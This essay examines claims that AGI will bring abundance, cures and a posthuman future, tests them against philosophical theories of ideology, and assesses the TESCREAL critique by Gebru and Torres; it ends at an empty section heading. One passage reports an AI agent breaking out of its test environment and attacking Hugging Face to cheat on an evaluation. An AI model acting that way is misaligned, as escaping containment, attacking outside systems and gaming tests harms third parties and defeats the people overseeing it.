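# Abundance after artificial general intelligence: coherent goal or ideology?

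## What is promised after artificial general intelligence, and who promises it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to build one, and their leaders have claimed that it will bring cures for most diseases, goods that cost next to nothing, and perhaps colonies in space. Some philosophers also hope for a future of minds that are no longer human. Critics, above all the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, reply that these promises together form an ideology that descends from eugenics and excuses harm to people alive now. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because there are several promises, made by people who disagree with each other.

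The argument uses several specialized terms. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, means AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as aging. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority; strong longtermism makes it the overriding one. Existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2002, covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so an unending world dictatorship would count even if everyone survived it. These ideas support one another. For example, if the future could hold vast numbers of good lives, losing it looks like the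 worst thing that could happen. But a person can hold one idea without the rest, and many people expect AI to make the world rich without having considered the far future, though Torres and Gebru think the ideas are more closely connected than this suggests.

### Nobody agrees on what AGI is

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on future technology and its risks. In 2002, they write, the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested it to two colleagues who needed a book title and wanted to distinguish flexible systems from "narrow" AI, which does one thing in one setting. Definitions have since multiplied, and they conflict with one another.

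OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. According to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind and now chairs it, wants a system with all the cognitive capacities of the human brain. His own test, as described in 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), would give the machine only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and require it to arrive, unprompted, at Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity.

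A system could pass one of these tests and fail the others. Software that did most paid desk work might come close to passing OpenAI's test but still fail the coffee test. Hassabis's test is so strict that almost all humans would fail it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that more technical care would not settle how to define AGI, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Whoever defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's definition leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. "Levels of AGI" (2023) objects to purely economic definitions but excludes physical tasks without explaining why. In the same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that the most important parts of AGI already existed, while granting that the language models of the time were weak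 at arithmetic and factual accuracy.

This is persuasive, but it weakens the forecasts more than the promises. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be a cure whatever people called the system that found it. Hassabis long put AGI five to ten years away, cut that to three to five early in 2026, and by October was saying two to three. 程 remarks drily that AGI had already arrived elsewhere the month before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, according to notes kept by the researcher Lockwood. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also dislikes the term and writes of "powerful AI" instead in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Two leaders who both expect AGI by 2030 may therefore be predicting different events. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that skeptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it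 is.

### Three promises

Speakers on both sides conflate three promises that are better treated separately. *Material abundance* is the promise that AI will make most goods and services very cheap and plentiful. *Human betterment* is the promise that AI will cure most diseases, lengthen lives and speed up science. The *posthuman future* is the promise that radically altered or digital minds will spread beyond Earth.

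None of these promises guarantees the next. Cheap robots could make goods plentiful without curing cancer, and a cure for cancer could be too expensive for most people. Someone can want both and still find the idea of copying a mind into a computer repellent. The evidence differs as well. Prices and wages bear on the first promise, and laboratory work and clinical trials on the second. For the third there is mostly philosophy and some physics, because nobody has a digital mind to examine. An objection that defeats one promise may therefore not apply to the others. The charge of eugenics, for instance, has a good deal of force against plans to redesign human beings but hardly any against cheaper housing.

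### Goods that cost almost nothing

*Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay from March 2021, is the most detailed version of material abundance and one of the oldest. Altman (2021) argues that wages drive costs at many stages of a supply chain, so prices will fall if software and robots do the work for much less. His example is a house that robots build with solar power, from materials they mine and refine on site. The house costs little more than the rent of the robots, and that rent falls once other robots build them. The title refers to the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at that rate for decades, which would reduce the price of a $300,000 house to about $300 after twenty years.

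The house stands on land that the buyer already owns. This condition matters because Altman expects land to gain value, since its supply is fixed. He also expects power to shift from labor to capital, and warns that most people will end up worse off than today if policy does not adapt. He proposes an American Equity Fund. Each year the government would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in cash, and distribute the proceeds among all adults. US companies were worth about $50 trillion and the land about $30 trillion. He assumes that both double in a decade and that the tax itself lowers their value by 15%. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it comes to roughly $13,500 a year for each of 250 million people. Altman has companies growing at about the same rate as over the past century, so the figure reflects very little effect from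 AI and is poor evidence of how rich AGI would make anyone. The proposal does show that he once had a mechanism in mind.

Altman's later essays promise more and include fewer calculations. He posted *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, according to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of the rhetoric of such essays. It foresees "massive prosperity" and allows that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Three thousand days from then falls in late 2032. In *The Gentle Singularity*, on 10 June 2025, Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, but those robots could then dig the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more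 robots. With abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", Altman writes, "we can theoretically have anything else", so the promise depends heavily on good governance. In June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan for sharing the benefits of AGI with billions of people through ever cheaper access to AI. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* found no detailed roadmap in it, whereas Altman had named a tax rate five years earlier.

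The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen would leave the distribution of abundance to the market. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he describes technology and markets together as a "techno-capital machine" that produces growth and abundance without end. Andreessen is a leading voice among accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. He denies being a utopian, though, and holds that human wants are infinite, so there will always be more to make and more jobs making it. The endless growth he promises would therefore never quite end scarcity.

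Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and helped to found OpenAI, makes the strongest claims on this point with the least argument. He has talked for years of a "universal high income", and in November 2025 he predicted that work would become optional within ten to twenty years. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk wrote on his platform X in July 2026, "We are in the Singularity." The singularity, a term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized, is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and nobody can foresee where technology will go next. In that sentence, Musk claims that this point has arrived but doesn't say what anyone will get from it.

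The older word for this kind of abundance is post-scarcity, and it used to mean something more modest. A columnist in the Korean newspaper 경향신문 recalled in April 2026 that it meant everyone could easily meet their basic needs and a good part of their other wants, though some things could stay scarce. Karl Marx, in 1875, imagined a society rich enough to give to each according to need. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only fifteen hours a week. Incomes rose much as he expected, but working hours have not fallen that far. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin turned post-scarcity into a political concept in the 1960s and 1970s. He and Marx both thought that the owners of the machines would keep the abundance for themselves, so ownership had to change first.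 Today's accelerationists expect capitalism itself to deliver abundance, and to do so faster if nobody slows it down. Altman's equity fund falls somewhere between these positions, since it keeps the existing owners and makes everyone else an owner too.

"Abundance" is also the name of a movement in American politics. Its best-known writers are the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, and it calls for more housing, more energy, quicker permits and a government able to build things. None of this requires AGI, but there is some overlap. In Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, a producer of the movement's annual conference listed "constructing the Machine God" among its tasks, at least partly in jest. The producer also cited an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could release up to $100 billion for philanthropy, some of it for causes like the abundance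 movement.

### Cures and longer lives

*Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest statement of the promise of human betterment. Amodei first describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. Parts of the description no longer sound exotic. It includes proving unsolved theorems, and in October 2026 Altman discussed OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in an interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

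Amodei then lists limits on how much intelligence can speed up progress. Cells grow at their own pace, some data do not exist yet, some systems are chaotic, and laws and habits cause delays. He still expects biology to speed up a great deal. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often long after the discoveries became possible. Biologists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is the bottleneck, and that millions of virtual biologists could therefore raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. He does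 not think they could make a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

From this he derives a list: reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cancer cases and deaths down by 95% or more, Alzheimer's disease prevented, most mental illness cured, and a human lifespan of 150. The lifespan prediction has the weakest support. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But most of that rise, as he acknowledges, came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and keeping a 120-year-old alive is a different problem. The drugs he cites that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% are more relevant evidence, though the effect may not carry over to humans.

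He is less sure about poverty, where people and institutions get in the way. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, twice the rate East Asian economies reached in their best decades. If the population stayed constant, ten years of that growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to about $12,400, which is near China's level. He calls this a goal to work for and does not expect it by default.

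Hassabis has promised much the same for longer. His plan from DeepMind's first day was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In February 2026 he predicted a golden age of discovery within ten to fifteen years and spoke of "radical abundance", according to Τα Νέα's *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). He can point to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Over three million researchers use it. Drug development has been slower. Isomorphic Labs, the Google company where Hassabis wants to make drug discovery a thousand times more efficient, still had its cancer drugs in preclinical testing in February 2026 and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year. In *Three Observations*, a post of February 2025, Altman imagines a world in which "we cure all diseases" and have much more time for our families.

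### Minds that are no longer human

Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is the best-known literary statement of the posthuman promise. It is a letter to a living human being from that person's possible future self. The future self urges the reader to defeat death from aging and disease, enlarge the mind, and raise well-being far beyond what a human brain now allows. He or she says that the best moment of the reader's life only hints at what is possible. Bostrom describes what such technology would be for, but sets no date and gives no blueprint.

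Company leaders are less explicit about a posthuman future. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman mentions brain-computer interfaces, supposes that some people "will probably decide to 'plug in'", and adds that "the merge happens slowly". In a 2023 post, he wanted AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe", a phrase that the economist Kaushik Basu, in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society*, considers alongside Altman's warning of "massive risks". Hassabis said in 2025 that people would begin colonizing the galaxy in 2030, according to Wilkins (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*; in early 2026 he spoke more loosely of AI opening the way to the stars. Andreessen wants a human population in the tens of billions and then settlements on other planets. Settling space would not by itself make the future posthuman,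 however, because the settlers could still be biological humans, and nothing in Andreessen's picture requires otherwise.

Amodei tries hardest to avoid promising a posthuman future. He complains that talk of uploaded minds and space travel reads like a fantasy for a narrow subculture, and although he thinks uploading is "almost certainly possible in principle", he does not expect it within the five to ten years he writes about. Yet he also hopes that people will control their weight, appearance and reproduction at will, and that most people now alive may get to live as long as they want. These hopes are transhumanist by the usual definition, whether or not he accepts the label. His essay moves from betterment to the posthuman somewhere between curing Alzheimer's disease and abolishing old age.

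### What they admit could go wrong

Altman has attached warnings to nearly all of these forecasts. In *The Intelligence Age* he wrote that if computing power stays scarce, nations may fight wars over AI and it may become a tool for the rich (heise online, *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*). In *The Gentle Singularity* he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He wants developers first to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and keep it out of the hands of any single person, company or country. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of a long interview, by August 2026 he mainly feared that people would lose control of AI and that, in trying to prevent this, they would concentrate power in a few hands. These fears conflict because the obvious way to guard against losing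 control is to let fewer people have the technology. Altman proposes to release systems, report accidents and correct course.

In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. Days later, Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be hugely positive. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, was unconvinced, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. By August, Altman admitted that he had overestimated how fast AI would change the world, because companies and people are slow to change their ways. He said he still copies and pastes his way through his email, even though OpenAI's own tool could do it for him.

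Amodei concedes the most about politics, where he sees no strong reason why AI should favor democracy or peace and thinks it may well favor propaganda and surveillance. He also expects AI eventually to do nearly everything so cheaply that the present economy stops making sense, and he has no settled proposal for what should replace it. In January 2026 he followed the hopeful essay with "The Adolescence of Technology", a long companion piece about the dangers.

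Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AGI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He was confident that people could handle the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves time. According to Exame, he said that neither the industry nor society was doing so because they were caught in a commercial and geopolitical race. By October he was also dismissing the bills before legislators, arguing that bad regulation does more harm than too little. It is hard to see who would slow the race if companies can't and governments shouldn't yet.

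Musk has warned about AI for years while building it. Andreessen concedes the least to such warnings. In his manifesto, he lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he says have demoralized society, and he argues that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder.

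## What would make a vision of the future an ideology?

Andreessen thinks harmful ideas have taken hold of his opponents, and Torres and Gebru think the same of him. "Ideology" is the usual word for such ideas, but it has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is any shared set of political ideas, such as liberalism, socialism or environmentalism, and the word implies no criticism. In the critical sense, it is a distorted set of beliefs that helps maintain unjust power.

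The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy is usually credited with coining the word "ideology". He meant a science of ideas that would teach people to notice when their wishes were leading them into error. Napoleon made it a term of abuse for reformers who wanted to run a country on abstract theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) recounts how the word eventually came to name the problem Destutt de Tracy had hoped to cure. The neutral sense also survived, even among Marxists such as Lenin, who supported what he called "socialist ideology".

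A critic might show that the people who run AI companies have read the same authors and expect much the same future. That would prove the descriptive charge, but it wouldn't show whether the ideas are wrong or whom they benefit, since doctors and trade unionists share ideas too. But many readers know "ideology" mainly as an insult, so they also hear the critical charge and take it as proved. Defenders can exploit the same confusion by replying that everyone has an ideology, including the critics. That is true in the descriptive sense but doesn't answer the critical charge.

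Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, add that people who use the word "ideology" critically usually think a reasonably just society could do without ideologies and would be better for it. The descriptive sense leaves open whether a large and diverse society could function without them.

### Geuss's three grounds, and the divine right of kings

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three grounds for criticizing a belief as ideological: epistemic, functional and genetic. The divine right of kings is a convenient test case because hardly anyone still defends it. The doctrine holds that a monarch receives his authority from God and answers to nobody else.

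A belief can be called ideological on epistemic grounds if it is false or if people arrived at it by a bad process. Defenders of the divine right of kings quoted Paul's teaching in Romans that God ordained the existing powers, but that would support anyone in power, including a usurper. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer tried to do better by tracing royal authority back to Adam's authority over his children. John Locke replied that nobody could say which living king was Adam's heir.

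Two of the epistemic faults listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matter especially for visions of the future. The first is mistaking one group's interest for everyone's, which we might suspect in the claim that AGI will benefit all of humanity. The second is mistaking something that could go otherwise for something inevitable, which we might suspect in the claim that somebody is bound to build AGI.

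A critic can object to even a true belief on functional grounds, because the complaint is that the belief helps some people dominate others. Divine right made rebellion a sin, and the English crown had the clergy read homilies on obedience to their congregations. To say that a belief has the *function* of supporting power is to say that it exists, or persists, because it supports power. A critic who claims this needs to find the mechanism that spreads such beliefs and weeds out their rivals, and for divine right the homilies are a good candidate. But the doctrine had more than one use, since James I also invoked it against the pope, who claimed the power to depose kings.

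It is also unclear how many subjects believed it. Critics of ideology have often assumed that oppressed people accept the ideas that justify their oppression, but the main evidence is that they seldom revolt, and fear explains that equally well. There is better evidence that rulers deceive themselves, since the people around them depend on them and have reason to flatter them. A king probably took more pleasure than a plowman did in the thought that God had chosen the king. So with AI, it makes sense to look at what the promise of abundance does for executives, investors and staff before asking whether it has fooled the public.

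### Does it matter where a belief came from?

On Geuss's genetic ground, a belief is ideological if it has a discreditable origin, usually one that its believers don't know about. Divine right also looks bad on this ground, because James wrote one of its best-known defenses himself in 1598, when he was king of Scotland.

However, rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and the dream is no evidence against the ring. Likewise, a king's argument for monarchy may be sound, and the only way to find out is to read it. Even if the hope for a posthuman future descends from eugenics, as Torres and Gebru argue, that alone would not show that the hope is mistaken.

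A belief's origin can still undermine it if the origin shows that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Suppose a woman learns that she believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because somebody gave her a pill that produces this belief. The belief is true, but the pill would have worked just as well if he had won, so she has no reason to trust the belief until she checks a history book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related problem, a fault of reflective endorsement, in which a person believes something only because of social facts that are no reason to believe it, and would stop believing it if they became aware of those facts. A villager who accepted divine right only because the crown had ordered the sermon was in roughly that position.

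The word "only" matters here because a debunking argument removes one ground for a belief and leaves any others standing. The head of a company that needs investors has a motive to promise cures whether or not cures are coming, so the promise by itself should count for little. But biologists can check AlphaFold's protein structures without trusting Hassabis. A critic who wants to debunk the belief in AI cures therefore has to show that money or ambition would have produced it anyway. The critic also has the harder task, which is easy to forget, of showing that believers have no independent evidence.

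Critics' views have social origins too. Buchanan and Levinson ask how a theorist in a society full of ideology can escape the distortions that supposedly affect everyone else. They suggest studying people who did, such as the first British abolitionists. Buchanan has observed that such moral pioneers tend to be well enough off to survive their neighbors' disapproval. This helps explain why some people are able to dissent, but it doesn't show that a particular dissenter is right. Critics of AGI also have careers and allies that may influence their views, so they need evidence that someone with different politics could check.

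### A stricter definition

The philosopher Tommie Shelby, trying to explain racism, developed a definition of ideology that requires more than any one of Geuss's grounds. For Shelby, an ideology is a widespread and fairly loose collection of beliefs and assumptions that gives a false picture of society and creates or maintains injustice *by means of* that false picture. This definition excludes true beliefs that prop up a tyrant and false beliefs that oppress nobody. The divine right of kings qualifies because the false belief that God had appointed the king made obedience seem a duty.

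Shelby's definition makes it harder to prove that AI companies are promoting an ideology. Suppose AGI will cure most cancers, and a company mentions this whenever legislators propose a safety rule. The promise helps the company, but it is true. A critic who accepts Shelby's definition would have to find a falsehood that makes the company's argument persuasive, perhaps the unstated assumption that the rule would delay the cures by years.

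A further difficulty is that nobody can yet compare forecasts with the facts. A critic can show that the evidence for a forecast is weak, but weakly supported forecasts sometimes come true. It may be more productive to examine what a vision implies about the present. Someone who promises that AGI will end hunger by making food plentiful implies that people go hungry because the world can't produce enough. But the world already grows enough food for everyone, and people go hungry largely because of poverty and war. That picture would be misleading even if AGI did end hunger.

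### Ideology or utopia

The sociologist Karl Mannheim, in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), treats ideologies and utopias as ways of thinking that don't fit the reality around them. Ideologies hide the true nature of a society and help stabilize it, while utopias inspire opposition groups to transform it. Moody's course notes *Karl Mannheim* give the example of belief in a paradise in the next life, which helps people endure hardship in this one. The belief becomes utopian when people try to bring paradise about now, as the preacher Thomas Müntzer and his followers did in the German Peasants' War of 1525.

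Mannheim conceded that it is very hard to tell a utopia from an ideology at the time. People who represent the existing order call an idea utopian if it could never come true from their point of view, and they may be unable to imagine any other. Only hindsight settles the matter, which is not much help to a legislator in 2026. An idea was a utopia if a later society realized it, and an ideology if it turned out to be merely a distorted picture of some past or potential order.

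A promise made by powerful firms does not fit neatly into either category. Musk expects work to become optional, which would overturn the present order, but he and Altman are hardly an opposition group. Together, these visions are utopian about work and disease but rather conservative about property, since neither Altman's equity fund nor Andreessen's market would remove the existing owners.

Marx's account of how one ruling class replaces another fits better. He argues that each new class has "to represent its interest as the common interest of all the members of society", a passage Ricoeur (1976) discusses at length in *Ideology and Utopia as Cultural Imagination*. The merchants and manufacturers of eighteenth-century Europe were often rich before they had much political power, and many attacked the old order in the name of everyone's liberty. AI companies may be in a similar position,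 since they are already powerful enough to lobby governments and hope for a world in which they would matter far more. Their promise could then be both a utopia in relation to today's order and an ideology in relation to the one that replaces it.

Ricoeur, a French philosopher, points out that a class can pass off its own interest as universal only if the idea of a universal interest already means something to people. People can then use that idea against whoever is abusing it. For instance, anyone can ask OpenAI for the roadmap missing from its plan to share the benefits of AGI. But if people accept low wages or lax rules today because they expect abundance to make up for them soon, the promise of abundance works much as the promise of heaven did in the sermon.

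Ricoeur thought that utopia, like ideology, has both healthy and pathological forms. The word literally means "nowhere", and he valued the distance that imagining a nowhere gives people from their own society, whose arrangements can otherwise look like the only possible ones. Keynes's fifteen-hour week, for example, still gives people a reason to ask why they work as much as they do. On Ricoeur's view, even critics of ideology, presumably including Torres and Gebru, need some idea of a better society, however hazy, to say what is distorted about the existing one. In its pathological form, utopia is an escape in which people enjoy the imaginary place and never ask how to get there. Karl Popper worried instead that a perfect end would seem to excuse violent means.

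### Desirable, viable, achievable

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright, a socialist, spent much of his career asking which alternatives to capitalism were worth pursuing and how to reach them. In a text published by Verso, he proposes to judge each alternative by whether it is desirable (worth wanting), viable (would work as intended and last) and achievable (people can get to it from where they are now). The tests form a hierarchy, because "not all desirable alternatives are viable, and not all viable alternatives are achievable".

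Most people would like the yearly payment from Altman's equity fund, but the fund's viability depends partly on whether companies would keep gaining value under the tax and whether later governments would leave the money alone. To be achievable, it would have to get through Congress, where the owners of the companies and the land would probably fight it. Amodei's cures are very desirable, but he has no settled proposal for the economy after powerful AI, so it is still unclear whether his wider vision is viable. People disagree about whether the posthuman future is even desirable.

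Wright's alternatives were mostly institutions that people could build with existing technology. Abundance after AGI also depends on engineering, since the systems have to be possible, do what their makers promise and stay under control. A goal has to be coherent before anyone can test it, which means its parts must be compatible and people must be able to tell whether they are getting closer to it. Disagreements over the definition of AGI make progress towards AGI itself difficult to judge.

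A vision can be a coherent goal and an ideology at once. In the 1860s many Americans wanted a railroad to the Pacific. They knew how to build it, and they finished it in 1869. Promoters of westward expansion also described the plains as empty land waiting for settlers. This false description helped the government justify taking the land from the people who lived there.

To show that the promise of AGI is an ideology in the critical sense, critics need to show that:

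- it gives a false or badly supported picture, either of the future or of the present;
- this picture itself helps to create or maintain an injustice, by a mechanism that the critics can identify;
- if they appeal to its origins, believers would have held it whether or not it was true, and have no good independent evidence for it.

To show that it is a coherent goal, defenders need to show that:

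- its parts are compatible, and people could tell whether they were getting closer to it;
- the people who would have to live with the result have good reason to want it;
- the result would work and last, economically and politically as well as technically;
- there is a way to get there from the present distribution of wealth and power.

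## Do seven movements form one ideology behind the pursuit of AGI?

The best-known attempt to show where the pursuit of AGI came from is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper Gebru and Torres published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these seven movements belong together, set off the race to build AGI, and descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

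The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Torres recalls that the draft was becoming unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, knew the leading Cosmist, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Gebru and Torres had to explain all this before they could make any point about him. Gebru had set out to write about eugenics in AI and was surprised by how directly the two were linked. Torres had spent about ten years in the movements before becoming a critic.

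Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can test a system for safety only if somebody has defined what it is for.
2. AGI is supposed to do anything, so nobody can properly test it for safety.
3. Rich organizations still treat building AGI as an obvious goal, although earlier attempts failed and did harm. Something other than sound engineering must explain this.
4. Seven overlapping movements explain much of it. Their members popularized the goal, founded the main laboratories and paid for them, because they expected AGI to bring utopia if it went well and feared extinction if it went badly.
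5. These movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics through transhumanism, and the old prejudices about race, class, sex, disability and intelligence are still widespread in them.
6. The systems that result harm marginalized people and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in eugenics, and that researchers should work on systems with defined tasks instead. But the advice about defined tasks follows from the point about testing and doesn't depend on the history, so a reader can accept it and still think the claim about eugenics is wrong.

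In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they used three kinds of evidence: writings by the movement's leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and the work of historians of eugenics and transhumanism. This is a reasonable way to trace a network, but it is less suited to finding out how many people in it share the beliefs of its best-known writers, because people who write manifestos are unusual.

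The paper's peer review was also unusual. In an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors of the special issue said that they had gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had told some contributors not to name power, or had complained that they generalized too much about people. Some of these objections probably came from timidity, but generalizing too much is the main fault critics find in the TESCREAL paper, and sympathetic reviewers were less likely to press the point.

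### The four less familiar movements

Extropianism was the first organized form of modern transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow started it in 1988 and named it after "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy, the unlimited growth of intelligence, order and vitality. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section, Extropians trusted free markets more than governments and saw optimism as almost a duty. Their institute closed in 2006, but in the 1990s their mailing list had attracted both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who now argues that superintelligence would kill everyone.

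Singularitarianism is the belief that the singularity is coming and that people should help bring it about. The Extropian Mark Plus coined the word in 1991. Most versions rely on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself, gets better at doing so, and soon far surpasses human intelligence. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a system, and the investor Peter Thiel eventually gave it more than $1.6 million. Yudkowsky became alarmed about AI in the early 2000s, and the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became a leading source of warnings about it.

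Modern Cosmism takes its name from Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth century, some of whom hoped that science would let people raise the dead and settle space. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived the name in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He expects people to merge with technology, spread to the stars and eventually engineer spacetime.

Rationalism here refers to the community around LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and has little to do with Descartes. The community's members use probability theory and research on cognitive biases to try to reason better. Many of them decided that AI was the most important thing to reason about.

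### Who founded the laboratories, and with whose money?

Bostrom's career is the best single piece of evidence that the movements are connected. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. His Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Torres adds that Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term by reference to transhumanism, and that he soon widened the definition to include utilitarian concerns about the total amount of value in the future. Effective altruists later adopted the concept, which is stronger evidence than the shared offices because it brought a transhumanist idea into a movement that had begun by working on global poverty.

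Goertzel did a lot to popularize the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book with that title in 2007, and he wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity. Torres has credited him with coining the term, which goes too far, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace it to Mark Gubrud and Shane Legg. But one of the people who made AGI a research goal certainly had a posthuman future in mind. Later users of the phrase may not, since OpenAI's definition, for instance, concerns economically valuable work.

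Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis asked Thiel for money after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute had helped to start. Thiel invested, as did Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also gave to Rationalist causes. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, added $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within about a year. Of that, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the most famous effective altruist donor and was later convicted of fraud.

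People at the laboratories have confirmed some of this influence. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, published in May 2026, quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was an early backer of Anthropic and joined the company in 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

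This evidence makes a good case that the movements influenced the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders and funders met through them, and at least one founder has said that their ideas mattered. The evidence is weaker for some of the individual movements. The Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011 and the word "longtermism" from 2017, so neither can have led anyone to found DeepMind in 2010. Torres replies that people who worked on existential risk were longtermists before the word existed. That is true of Bostrom, but it also means that the influence came from a few people and ideas, and that most of the movements in the acronym add little to the explanation.

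Diagrams of who funded whom can also mislead. Globaia's guide lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's AI company. The money actually went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI but which is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

Keeping the race going has taken far more money than starting it. By 2023 Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and few people think Cosmism motivated Microsoft. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's companies in November 2022 roughly tested whether Anthropic depended on donors who shared its founders' outlook. If it had, it should have been in serious trouble, but Amazon and Google committed billions of dollars to it the following year. Torres accepts that such companies expect a profit, but told Hendrix that profit is about half of the explanation, or perhaps less, and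 that the movements explain why there were laboratories for large companies to invest in.

### Would anyone be building AGI without them?

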